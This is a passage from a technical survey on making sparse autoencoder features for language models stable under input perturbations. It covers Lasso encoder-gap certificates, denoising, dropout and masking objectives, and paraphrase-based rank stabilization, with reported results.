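Here $D$ is the dictionary, with one unit-length direction $d_i$ per feature. The objective is essentially the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty, but a Lasso solver searches for the best code for each input, whereas an SAE's encoder computes one in a single pass. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) therefore treats an SAE as a fast approximation to the Lasso.

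Let $e = h - D\varphi(h)$ be the part of the input that the code leaves unexplained. At the solution, every active feature satisfies $|d_i\cdot e| = \lambda$ and every inactive one satisfies $|d_i\cdot e| \le \lambda$. The difference $\lambda - |d_i\cdot e|$ measures how far an inactive feature is from becoming active, so it serves as the margin.

Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, used this difference to define what later work calls the encoder gap. For a dictionary of $p$ features,

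$$\tau_s(h) = \max_{|I| = p-s}\ \min_{i\in I}\ \big(\lambda - |d_i\cdot e|\big).$$

$\tau_s$ is the smallest margin among the features left after excluding the $s$ features that are active or closest to becoming active. A larger $s$ can therefore give a larger margin. If ten features are active and an eleventh is almost tied with them, $\tau_{10}$ is nearly zero, but $\tau_{11}$ may be large.

Mehta and Gray studied changes to the dictionary rather than the input. They proved that the code moves only a limited distance if the dictionary changes by no more than $\tau^2\lambda/43$. For a gap of $\tau = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, this limit is less than 0.00005. A second theorem guarantees that the same features stay active, but it also requires every active value to be well above zero and every inactive feature to be well short of activating. It therefore does not apply when any feature is close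 to the boundary.

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, applied the gap to changes in the input. Suppose that someone adds a perturbation of length at most $\nu$ to $h$. Their argument has four steps:

1. The reconstruction $D\varphi(h)$ moves by at most $\nu$. This holds for any dictionary.
2. The unexplained part $e$ is the input minus the reconstruction, so it moves by at most $2\nu$.
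3. Each $d_i$ has length one, so $|d_i\cdot e|$ rises by at most $2\nu$. If $\tau_s > 2\nu$, it stays below $\lambda$ for all the $p-s$ features in the set $I$, and they stay inactive.
4. The old and new codes can then differ in at most $s$ features. If the dictionary doesn't shrink any combination of $s$ features too much, a small change in the reconstruction implies a small change in the code.

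The last step uses the restricted isometry constant $\eta_s$, the smallest number for which $\|Dz\|^2 \ge (1-\eta_s)\|z\|^2$ and $\|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\eta_s)\|z\|^2$ hold for every code $z$ with $s$ active features. The result is

$$\|\varphi(h+v)-\varphi(h)\| \le \frac{\nu}{\sqrt{1-\eta_s}} \qquad \text{whenever } \|v\|\le\nu \text{ and } \tau_s(h) > 2\nu.$$

The sparsity guarantee only prevents features in $I$ from switching on. Active features can still switch off, and any spare features among the $s$ can switch on or off. However, a feature with a large value can't switch off, because that would move the code further than the bound allows.

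Step 1 holds without any assumption about overlap or margins. For an exact Lasso code, the reconstruction never changes by more than the input does, so the only difficulty is that the features producing it can change. A TopK SAE lacks this guarantee, as the first toy case showed.

The gap cannot exceed $\lambda$, so the guarantee covers perturbations up to $\lambda/2$ at most. Raising $\lambda$ allows a larger gap but produces a code that fits the input less closely. Sulam and colleagues saw this trade-off in a handwritten-digit classifier with 256 features. Raising $\lambda$ from $0.2$ to $0.3$ let them certify larger perturbations but limited what the code could represent. They certified only that the predicted digit would stay the same, which is less demanding than keeping the same features active.

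### Why the guarantees may not reach language-model SAEs

The most basic obstacle is that an SAE's encoder doesn't solve the Lasso. The optimality conditions behind the encoder gap hold only at an exact solution, which Sulam and colleagues compute when they apply their certificate. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) partly addresses this problem. It looks for a radius around an input within which a chosen set of inactive units stays inactive and the output changes smoothly, and shows that both ReLU networks and Lasso codes have such radii. For a ReLU SAE, the radius is the smallest value of $-a_i/\|w_i\|$ over the chosen inactive features. Choosing fewer features gives a larger radius but a weaker limit on how fast the code can change. On typical networks, the local limit was two to three times tighter than the global Lipschitz constant,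 a modest improvement. For TopK and JumpReLU, the chosen set would have to include every inactive feature, and the active features would have to stay on, because otherwise a jump could break the smooth bound.

Overlap between features also weakens the guarantee. Computing $\eta_s$ for a given dictionary is generally intractable, but it is at most $(s-1)\mu$. With $s=32$, 3,072 features and 768 dimensions, this upper limit is 0.97 if every pair has the smallest possible overlap, and the guarantee would allow the code to move nearly six times as far as the input. With 12,288 features and $s=128$, the limit is above 4, which is too large to give any guarantee. The true constant could be much lower than these limits, but a single pair of near-duplicates keeps it high. The pair in the worked example makes $\eta_s$ at least 0.997, so the best available bound on the code's movement is about 18 times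 the input shift. This bound applies even to activations that involve neither feature, because $\eta_s$ covers every possible combination of features.

Classical proofs that the Lasso finds the right active set require that inactive features not correlate too strongly with active ones. Chaudhry and colleagues state that overcomplete dictionaries for language models necessarily violate this condition. They conclude that the ideal code itself becomes unstable as overlap grows, an instability they measure with the Hoffman constant, and this would make the code hard for any one-pass encoder to reproduce. As with Makhzani and Frey's condition, though, a violation doesn't prove that a particular code is unstable.

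The guarantees cover only shifts shorter than half the gap. Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps on small images. Applying the guarantees to a language model would require comparing the gap with the shifts that real edits cause, and changing a word may well move the activation much further than any of these theorems cover.

### What training can change

The most direct approach is to widen the margins by penalising any score close to the cutoff, but this is likely to make the reconstruction worse. A weak feature near the cutoff often reflects something weakly present in the text, so forcing every feature to be clearly on or off would distort some of them.

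Shrinking the differences between encoder weights helps only if the scores stay apart, since otherwise the margins shrink too. Reducing the overlap between features increases $\|w_i - w_j\|$, which by itself shortens the flip distance, but it also reduces interference, so fewer features should end up near the cutoff. Penalties on the code's size also have limits. *Explicit Bounds on Hoffman Constants for Sparse Polyhedral Regularizers* (2026) finds that adding a squared penalty to the Lasso does not change the interaction between active and inactive features.

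An objective can also leave the margins narrow and try to keep the features near the cutoff in the same order, so that the same feature is selected for a text and its paraphrase. This is a much weaker requirement than a wide gap on every activation, but training needs paired texts. Training against the worst case doesn't need them, and for any two features it doesn't need a search either, because the most damaging shift always points along $w_j - w_i$.

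The remaining option is to reduce the shift that reaches the scores. A steadier underlying model would do this by making $\delta$ smaller. The encoder can achieve something similar by learning weights whose differences avoid the directions in which harmless edits move the activation, which lowers $\rho_i$ without shrinking the weights. It has to be trained on realistic shifts to learn those directions, because noise that is equally strong in every direction contains no information about them.

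## Training on noisy or masked inputs

Corrupting the inputs during training is the simplest way to expose an SAE to the kind of shifts that edits cause, because it needs neither paired texts nor a search for damaging edits. Two recent studies trained language-model SAEs this way, one by zeroing random parts of the activation and the other by masking words in the text. Both report better features, but neither compared a text's codes before and after an edit, so we don't know whether the features became steadier.

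### What the SAE has to rebuild

Let $r(h)$ be the reconstruction that the SAE produces from $h$, and let $\tilde h = h + \varepsilon$ be a corrupted activation. A denoising loss feeds in the corrupted activation and compares the result with the clean one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{den} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - r(\tilde h)\|^2.$$

Data augmentation feeds in the same corrupted activation but also uses it as the target:

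$$\mathcal{L}_{aug} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde h - r(\tilde h)\|^2.$$

Only the denoising loss asks the SAE to ignore the corruption. Under augmentation, a corrupted activation is one more example to reproduce, corruption included.

In the first toy SAE, the feature swap raises the squared error under denoising but not under augmentation. The activation was $(3.0,\ 1.1,\ 4.0)$, and the squared error for this unshifted input was 0.85. Lowering the second coordinate to 0.9 swapped one feature for another and produced the reconstruction $(3.0,\ 0,\ 4.0)$. Augmentation compares this reconstruction with the shifted activation, which gives an error of 0.81, while denoising compares it with the original activation, which gives 1.21.

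Denoising autoencoders predate SAEs for language models. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) set a fixed share of each input's components to zero and trained the network to restore them. They wanted partly destroyed inputs to "yield almost the same representation", which is close to what people now want from an SAE. But their loss measures only how well the network reconstructs the input, not how similar the representations are, and they judged the method by how well it pretrained deep networks to classify images of handwritten digits.

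### What small noise adds to the loss

For small Gaussian noise, we can work out what denoising adds to the ordinary loss. Suppose that every component of $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. While the active set $A$ stays the same, the SAE is a linear map plus a constant, so

$$r(h+\varepsilon) = r(h) + J\varepsilon, \qquad J = \sum_{i\in A} d_i w_i^\top,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its encoder row. The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian of the reconstruction map, and it gives the change in the reconstruction for any small change in the input. Substituting this into the denoising loss and averaging over the noise gives

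$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\|h - r(h) - J\varepsilon\|^2 = \|h-r(h)\|^2 + \sigma^2\|J\|_F^2.$$

The cross term disappears because the noise averages to zero. $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$, so adding noise penalizes how much the reconstruction changes with the input.

Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved the same formula for smooth autoencoders, assuming near-perfect reconstruction and near-zero noise. An SAE needs neither assumption as long as the noise doesn't switch any feature on or off, because the SAE is affine while its active set is fixed. The formula fails once the active set changes. Alain and Bengio also contrast this penalty with that of the contractive autoencoder, which penalizes only the encoder's Jacobian.

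*NAE* (Rafae and Landwehr, 2026), a paper on autoencoders that generate data, shows that augmentation, which uses the noisy input as the target, adds $\sigma^2\|I-J\|_F^2$ to the loss, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This term pushes $J$ toward the identity, which would pass every shift through unchanged, whereas denoising pushes $J$ toward zero. A TopK SAE can't get close to the identity because its $J$ has a rank of at most $k$. With $k=32$ and 768-dimensional activations, $\|I-J\|_F^2$ is at least 736, so most of what Gaussian augmentation adds is a constant that training can't reduce.

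If the encoder rows equal the decoder directions and have length one, the two penalties are easy to compare. Let $O$ be the sum of $(d_i\cdot d_j)^2$ over all ordered pairs of different active features, and let $m$ be the number of coordinates in an activation. Then

$$\|J\|_F^2 = k + O, \qquad \|I-J\|_F^2 = m - k + O.$$

Both penalties discourage overlap between features that fire together. In the first toy SAE, features 1 and 4 overlap by 0.8 and would add 1.28 to either penalty if both were active. Unlike the other penalty, denoising also favors smaller encoder weights, but shrinking them all uniformly leaves the flip distances of a TopK SAE unchanged. To make the active set steadier, denoising has to shrink some directions more than others or change what happens at the cutoff.

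The Jacobian penalty is unaffected by the near-duplicates in the second toy SAE. Features 2 and 3 overlap by 0.997 but never fire together at $k=2$, so their overlap doesn't enter $O$. A denoising loss penalizes a swap only as much as the swap worsens the reconstruction, so noise strong enough to swap these features adds little to the loss. The code moves by 2.83, but the denoising error rises only from 0.0009 to about 0.017, on an activation with a squared length of 100.

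### Stronger noise and the cutoff

Noise large enough to switch features on or off has effects that the small-noise formula omits. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) derived these effects for a ReLU autoencoder with a denoising loss in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*. They conclude that training with noise favours sparse codes, pre-activations far from zero, and encoder weights that specialise in different parts of the data.

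Training with noise favours wide margins because of the ReLU. Noise gives the score of feature $i$ a standard deviation of $\sigma\|w_i\|$. The ReLU turns negative scores into zeros, so the noise no longer cancels out and the feature's average value rises. By the formula in their derivation, this increase is 0.40 standard deviations for a feature with a clean score of exactly zero, 0.083 for one whose score is one standard deviation above or below zero, and 0.0085 at two. The increase makes the reconstruction worse, so training tends to move scores away from zero. It also favours keeping most features off, because active features pass noise to the decoder and inactive ones block it.

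The relevant quantity is the score divided by $\sigma\|w_i\|$, which is a ReLU feature's flip distance divided by the constant $\sigma$. Bricken and colleagues likewise note that longer weights can't raise it. This connection to flip distance is the best theoretical reason to expect denoising to make an active set steadier, and it applies most directly to ReLU SAEs. In a TopK SAE, the cutoff depends on the other features, and a swap between similar features adds almost nothing to the loss, as the near-duplicates show.

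The experiments support the sparsity prediction. Bricken and colleagues trained a network of 10,000 hidden units on embeddings of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with no sparsity penalty, and found that fewer units fired as the noise increased. Training on the Jacobian penalty alone did not produce sparse codes. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues had found a similar gap in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* (2016). With ReLU units and encoder weights of fixed length, real noise made the codes sparser, but the analytic penalties for two related autoencoders did not. They offered a different explanation, that the first-order effect of the noise averages to zero in theory but not over the finite number of noisy samples in a training run. When they trained on that first-order term alone, the codes still became sparser. Under either explanation, replacing real noise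 with the Jacobian formula removes some of the noise's influence on which features fire.

Adding noise later in the network is also possible. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, considered noise on the input, on the scores and on the hidden values, and derived a penalty for each. They concluded that input noise pushes hidden units toward perpendicular directions. Bricken and colleagues later corrected two of their equations, including the one for input noise, but the formula for $\|J\|_F^2$ above supports the same conclusion for units that fire together. For dropout on the hidden values, which sets each to zero at random, the penalty is

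$$p(1-p)\sum_i (z_i\,\|d_i\|)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of keeping a value. In an SAE this noise would act after the selection of features, so it could teach the decoder to tolerate a missing feature but would put no direct pressure on the encoder to keep that feature active.

Adding noise to the scores would put it in the right place. However, Bricken and colleagues found that deeper networks could avoid the effect of noise injected between layers by making the preceding weights very large. This should be harder for an SAE whose decoder directions must have length one, because inflated scores would ruin the reconstruction.

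### Weak directions pay most

Denoising costs accuracy on clean inputs, and a single linear direction is enough to show how much. Let $x$ be the activation's value along that direction, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and let the noise have variance $n$. The autoencoder multiplies its noisy input by a gain $g$. Its expected loss is

$$(1-g)^2 s^2 + g^2 n,$$

where the first part is lost signal and the second is noise that gets through. Setting the derivative to zero gives

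$$g = \frac{s^2}{s^2+n}.$$

On clean inputs the autoencoder then loses a share $(1-g)^2$ of the direction's variance. For noise with variance $n=0.1$, the results are as follows.

| Signal variance | Best gain | Variance lost on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 83% |

In *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018) derived the same gain for every direction of a linear autoencoder. They described the result as a benefit because training with noise can make the network ignore directions that carry little signal. They also showed that the noise is equivalent to a weight penalty whose strength adapts to each direction. Dropping weak directions may do no harm in image compression or classification, but in interpretability it could remove a rare or faint concept that people are looking for.

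Explained variance can hide this loss. If an activation varies along only two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.01, the autoencoder in the table still recovers about 98% of the total variance, even though the weaker direction has almost vanished. In a TopK SAE, shrinking the weak features more than the strong ones could also push the weak ones out of the top $k$. The active set might become steadier as a result, but it would no longer include those features.

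Augmentation doesn't have this drawback in this example, because its loss, $(1-g)^2(s^2+n)$, is minimized at a gain of 1. It can still make a real SAE less accurate on clean text, since the SAE has to represent both clean and corrupted activations with a limited number of features.

One way to reduce the added reconstruction error on clean inputs is to remove the noise before training ends. Bricken and colleagues gradually lowered the noise to zero and found that their single-layer networks stayed sparse and reconstructed clean inputs as well as a network trained without noise, although the stronger noise levels left some units dead. They did not test whether the codes remained stable under input perturbations, and they explicitly make no claim about adversarial attacks. In the linear example, removing the noise returns the gain to 1 and restores the original sensitivity.

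Gaussian noise does not resemble the shifts that edits cause, which makes its drawbacks harder to accept. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so an SAE on GPT-2 that needs protection along one direction must also resist noise in the other 767. A more basic mismatch is that the activation of a paraphrase is an ordinary clean input, with no noise for the SAE to remove. Alain and Bengio show that a regularised autoencoder stays sensitive along directions in which the training data vary and becomes insensitive in the others. Wording varies a great deal in any large collection of text, so the SAE may well have to preserve the directions in which a paraphrase moves the activation.

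Choosing the noise directions better could help. If the noise has covariance $\Sigma$, the denoising penalty becomes $\mathrm{tr}(J\Sigma J^\top)$, which penalizes changes in the reconstruction only along the directions that $\Sigma$ covers. This would require estimating $\Sigma$ from real edits.

### Dropout on the activations

Pan, Wang and Lei (2025), in *Beyond Sparsity*, applied denoising to TopK SAEs, though their aim was to reduce redundancy. They report that only 85% of the features in a standard TopK SAE are unique, and give the example of two features that both respond to words ending in "ing". Such duplicates take up room in the dictionary that other features could use.

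Their corruption is dropout on the SAE's input, and the target is the original activation. They call the method a "denoising-based augmentation strategy", which runs the two names together, but the loss is a denoising loss. It also keeps the ordinary reconstruction term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - r(h)\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux} + \beta\,\|h - r(\tilde h)\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is an auxiliary loss and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

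Keeping the clean term should reduce the variance lost to denoising. In the linear Gaussian example, it has the same effect as reducing the noise variance from $n$ to $n\beta/(1+\beta)$. With $\beta=1$ and $n=0.1$, a direction of variance 0.1 loses 11% of its variance instead of 25%. The exact figures don't apply to dropout, whose noise is larger on coordinates with larger values.

Pan and colleagues trained SAEs with and without dropout on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. The features scored higher with dropout on all three measures of diversity. Coverage is the share of directions in a reference bank of features that closely match a feature in the SAE. Effective rank measures how evenly the SAE's features spread over the available dimensions, and semantic volume measures how widely their written descriptions spread.

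This fits the penalty on overlap. Two redundant features that fire together make $O$ larger, so training with noise pushes the SAE to separate them or use one of them for something else. Fewer near-duplicates should also mean fewer near-ties at the cutoff, which would help stability. But $O$ leaves out redundant pairs that fire one at a time, as in the second toy SAE, and those pairs cause swaps. Pan and colleagues did not test the codes on perturbed inputs, so their results don't show whether the extra diversity made the active set more stable.

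Pan and colleagues also give little evidence on whether the method harms reconstruction or interpretability. They list "Better Reconstruction Quality" among the findings but give no figures for it. Reconstruction could improve if removing duplicates frees enough features to outweigh the shrinkage. They describe the features as "more interpretable" in the abstract, but on the poster they report only that interpretation scores did not fall.

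### Masking words in the text

Gaussian noise and dropout alter activations directly, whereas Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, corrupt the input text. They replace each token with "..." at 30% probability, run the altered text through the frozen language model, and train the SAE on the resulting activations. For example, the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" might become "Office ... Sees Profit ... Views".

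The SAE then has to reconstruct the activations of the masked text, so the masking is data augmentation. Training does not require the code, or even the reconstruction, to be the same with and without the masks. Narayanaswamy and colleagues instead aim to reduce feature absorption, which lets the SAE use one fewer active feature whenever a general concept and a specific one occur together. Masking breaks up these combinations and should reduce this benefit.

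If each token is masked independently with 30% probability, a ten-token text has less than a 3% chance of staying intact, so an SAE trained on longer passages almost never receives activations from intact text.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK selection and 4,096 features. They trained on 500 million tokens, at one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and at four values of L0. The table compares these SAEs with SAEs trained on unmasked text. A higher absorption score means less absorption.

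| Model and L0 | Absorption score, unmasked | Absorption score, masked | Explained variance, unmasked | Explained variance, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 72.2% | 71.3% |
| Pythia, 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| Pythia, 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| Pythia, 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| Gemma, 20 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemma, 40 | 97.4 | 98.8 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
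| Gemma, 80 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| Gemma, 160 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 69.9% | 71.1% |

At an L0 of 20, masking reduced absorption in both models. If the score is 100 minus the percentage absorbed, absorption fell by about a sixth on Pythia and by two fifths on Gemma. Masking also lowered explained variance on Pythia by 0.9 percentage points. At an L0 of 160, it instead raised explained variance by about one point in both models. Narayanaswamy and colleagues suggest that masking matters less for absorption at high L0 because an SAE with more active features already has room for both general and specific features. This would explain a smaller benefit, but not the better reconstruction, or why masking worsened absorption on Gemma at L0s of 80 and 160.

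Some of these differences are too small to interpret. All eight explained-variance figures for Gemma are multiples of 1/256, apparently because low-precision arithmetic rounded them, and the gaps at 20, 40 and 80 are each only 1/256. Narayanaswamy and colleagues give no error bars, so the one-point gap at 160 could reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

They used three other measures: how well a few features can classify text, how precisely removing selected features affects one class, and how well removing features can eliminate a misleading correlation. Across all five measures and four values of L0, masking gave the better score in 14 of 20 comparisons on Pythia and 10 of 20 on Gemma. The Gemma result is no better than chance, although they describe the improvement as consistent across all the metrics. The largest gain was in removing misleading correlations on Pythia at an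 L0 of 160, where the score rose from 8.4 to 20.2. However, an audit of the benchmark casts doubt on two of the five measures.

The masking rate has a clear effect on the trade-off. On Pythia at an L0 of 20, Narayanaswamy and colleagues compared four rates.

| Share of tokens masked | Absorption score | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.1 | 72.2% |
| 20% | 87.4 | 71.9% |
| 30% | 88.5 | 71.3% |
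| 50% | 89.6 | 69.5% |

Each increase in the rate raises the absorption score by a little over a point, but at higher rates each point gained comes with a larger loss of explained variance. The loss is about 0.25 points between rates of 0 and 20%, 0.54 between 20 and 30%, and 1.5 between 30 and 50%. A rate of 30% is a reasonable compromise, but someone who cared mostly about reconstruction would choose a lower one.

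Narayanaswamy and colleagues came closest to testing robustness when they trained classifiers on the SAE features and tested them on eight datasets that differed from the training data. At an L0 of 20, masking raised the average score by 1.48% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma, although classifiers trained on the raw activations still did better. These tests measure transfer to new data. Although the paper has "robustness" in its title, they did not test whether the features stay stable when inputs are paraphrased or adversarially edited.

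The same masked texts could be used in a denoising loss, with the activation from the intact text as the target. This would train the SAE to ignore the masks, using realistic activation shifts produced by the language model. But masking a word removes information. If the hidden word is "not", the SAE would have to infer whether the original sentence was negative, and the prediction that minimizes squared error is an average of the possible activations. A code that stayed the same when "not" was masked would be wrong about one of the two texts.

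## Training on pairs of texts with the same meaning

A paraphrase changes the wording of a text but, unlike a mask, doesn't remove information, so it makes sense to train an SAE to give both versions the same features. In the most direct test so far, Huang and colleagues added a loss term that compares texts with their paraphrases. On texts not used to choose the method, rare features became 8.8 percentage points more likely to stay active after rewording, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. However, rare features also became more likely to fire on unrelated texts, so only a little of the gain is clearly due to shared meaning.

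### A term that compares two codes

Let $h$ and $h'$ be the activations of a text and its paraphrase, with codes $z$ and $z'$. The general form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \|h'-\hat{h}'\|^2 + \lambda\,D(z,z'),$$

where $D$ measures how much the codes differ. Each activation is still its own reconstruction target, whereas a denoising loss would ask the SAE to turn $h'$ into $h$.

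If the two texts have identical codes, they also have identical reconstructions. The best single reconstruction for both activations is their midpoint, which leaves a total squared error of $\tfrac12\|h-h'\|^2$. This minimum error grows as the paraphrase moves the activation further. A loss term that compares only the active sets allows a lower error, because the features can still take different values.

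A training term that rewards matching outputs for paraphrases also rewards a model for giving the same output to every input. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran into this problem in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They wanted MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, to give the same yes-or-no answer to two phrasings of a question about a chest X-ray, so they trained a small set of added weights to match its answer probabilities for both. Within the first pass through the training data, the model learned to say "Yes" to every question, which made its answers almost perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance.

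Adding a term for correct answers solved the problem. Rephrasing then changed the answer on 7 of 158 questions, down from 23, while the number of correct answers fell only from 133 to 130. This experiment trained the model, not an SAE, but the same shortcut exists for SAE codes.

An SAE has some protection against collapse because it must also reconstruct its input, and a constant code can reproduce only an average activation. But if the agreement term covers only some of the features, those features can still become constant while the others reconstruct the input. A feature that fires on every text also satisfies the agreement term perfectly.

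Contrastive losses address this by comparing each code with the codes of unrelated texts as well. For text $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the usual version is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(s(z_i,z_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s(z_i,z_j')/\tau)},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two codes and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. If all codes are the same, the loss is $\log N$, or 5.5 for a batch of 256. If every pair matches perfectly and unrelated texts share no features, it falls to about 0.01 at a temperature of 0.1. A constant code is therefore no longer a cheap solution.

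### Larger values of k make rare features less stable

Huang and colleagues first investigated why features drop out. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small for every combination of three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features) and three values of $k$ (32, 64 and 128), with three random seeds each. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They called a feature rare if it fired on between 0.5% and 5% of activations.

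Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497. Width made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. The larger $k$ also reduced the squared reconstruction error, from 1.35 to 0.89 at the largest width. Choosing $k$ by reconstruction error alone would therefore produce less stable rare features.

Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity rose with L0, but they tested mostly strong activations, which are usually far from the cutoff. Huang and colleagues also counted weak activations, and a larger $k$ adds many of those. The rare group, features that fire on 0.5 to 5% of activations, also changes with $k$. At a width of 12,288, the average feature fires on at most 0.26% of activations when $k=32$ and 1.04% when $k=128$, so this range contains different kinds of features in the two SAEs.

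Huang and colleagues divided the selected features into eight equal groups by margin, and the results support the idea that features near the cutoff are the fragile ones. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest away.

These figures probably make the margin look more predictive than it is. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of 295 text pairs, so they appear to include every feature in the top $k$, even those that the ReLU then set to zero. The drop rates in the eight groups imply an AUROC of about 0.90 for predicting dropouts from margins, but Huang and colleagues report 0.728 for the same layer. In their check on a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, which covers only active features, the relationship was still strong, with the drop rate falling from 61.8% nearest the threshold to 1.5% farthest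 away.

Changes in rank may not explain all the dropouts either. In the third of the eight groups, 83% of features dropped out, yet their average rank on the paraphrase was 119.5, inside the top 128. Many of them probably stayed in the top 128 but dropped out because their scores were zero or below.

### Correcting the order at the cutoff

The method that Huang and colleagues propose, pairwise rank stabilization, leaves the margins alone and tries to keep the same features above the cutoff. Alongside ordinary reconstruction training, each step does the following with a text $x$ and its paraphrase $x'$:

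1. Find the set $S(x)$ of features that are active on the original text.
2. Rank all the features by their scores on the paraphrase, and take the $R$ features just below the cutoff, ranked $k+1$ to $k+R$.
3. Combine the scores of those $R$ features into one smooth average, which gives more weight to the higher scores:

$$B_R(x') = \tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j}\exp\big(a_j(x')/\tau\big)\Big).$$

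4. Penalise every feature in $S(x)$ whose score on the paraphrase doesn't exceed this average by at least $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rank} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i\in S(x)}\big[\gamma - (a_i(x') - B_R(x'))\big]_+.$$

The subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero. The main experiment uses $\gamma=0.01$, $\tau=1$, $R=8$ and $\lambda=0.004$.

Suppose, for example, that $k=2$, $R=2$, and features 1 and 2 are active on the original text. On the paraphrase, feature 1 scores 5.0, feature 3 2.1, feature 4 2.0, feature 5 1.8 and feature 2 only 1.5. Feature 3 is therefore active instead of feature 2. The features just below the cutoff are 4 and 5, and their smooth average is 1.905. Feature 1 scores well above this average, so it adds nothing to the loss. Feature 2 adds $0.01-(1.5-1.905)=0.415$, so training raises its score on the paraphrase and lowers the scores of features 4 and 5.

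If the other scores stay the same, the penalty vanishes once feature 2 scores about 2.02, but feature 2 needs more than 2.1 to overtake feature 3 and become active again. The loss also doesn't compare the text with unrelated texts, so a feature can satisfy it by scoring highly on every text.

On the validation texts, the method raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.585 to 0.707, a gain of 12.3 points, in SAEs with 12,288 features and $k=128$. All sixteen combinations of $\lambda$ and $R$ raised sensitivity, by 4.9 to 12.3 points. Because the researchers chose the best combination on these same texts, the results on 856 other source texts, with 1,712 paraphrase pairs, are more reliable. Sensitivity on those texts rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.8 points, and about 45% of the rare features still dropped out.

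The average squared error rose from 0.880 to 0.888, a difference smaller than its standard error, and the share of live features stayed at 96.7%. Lowering $k$ to 32 would probably give a similar gain in sensitivity, but at this width it would raise the error to 1.35.

### The objectives that did worse

Huang and colleagues compared seven other objectives on the same validation texts. Paraphrase consistency rewards overlap between the two active sets, and contrastive alignment also uses unrelated texts as negatives. The remaining objectives are meant to widen the gap at the cutoff. The hinge penalty acts on the gap between the $k$th and next score, and the smooth boundary penalty replaces that next score with $B_R$. The rare-feature penalty applies the same idea only to rare features. The near-tie column gives the share of texts on which the $k$th and next scores differ by less than 0.01.

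| Added objective | Rare-feature sensitivity | Near-ties | Squared error | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 54.0% | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Pairwise rank stabilization | 0.707 | 54.4% | 0.888 | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase consistency | 0.655 | 53.7% | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Smooth boundary | 0.586 | 54.0% | 0.888 | 96.7% |
| Hinge boundary | 0.580 | 54.2% | 0.889 | 96.6% |
| Rare-feature margin | 0.562 | 52.2% | 0.819 | 97.3% |
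| Contrastive alignment | 0.505 | 54.0% | 0.881 | 96.8% |
| Global margin and consistency | 0.432 | 27.4% | 3.566 | 73.4% |
| Global margin | 0.428 | 26.8% | 3.584 | 73.2% |

The global margin penalty halved the share of near-ties at the cutoff, as intended, but it quadrupled the error and left more than a quarter of the features dead. The resulting error of 3.584 is worse than the 2.786 of a baseline SAE with only 768 features and $k=16$. Sensitivity also fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain. It is 15.6 points from a baseline of 0.585, but 3 points from the baseline of 0.454 given in a second comparison in the appendix, which has the same error figures.

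Rank stabilization did not reduce the near-ties. This supports the argument that a feature can stay active without a wide margin if its rank relative to other features is stable.

Plain paraphrase consistency is underrated. It gained 7.1 points, more than the rank loss did at its weakest settings. Huang and colleagues report a search over settings only for the rank loss, and they did not test plain consistency on the held-out texts.

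The 8-point drop in sensitivity from contrastive alignment may partly come from how sensitivity is measured. A feature that fires on every text gets a perfect score, and a contrastive loss discourages such features. The contrastive loss could therefore lower the score by making features more specific, which would be an improvement. Checking this would require knowing how often the features fire on unrelated texts, which Huang and colleagues report only for the baseline and the rank loss.

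### How much of the gain depends on meaning

For that comparison, Huang and colleagues checked whether rare features active on a text were also active on its paraphrase and on a paraphrase of a different text.

| | True paraphrase | Unrelated paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.690 | 0.452 | 0.238 |
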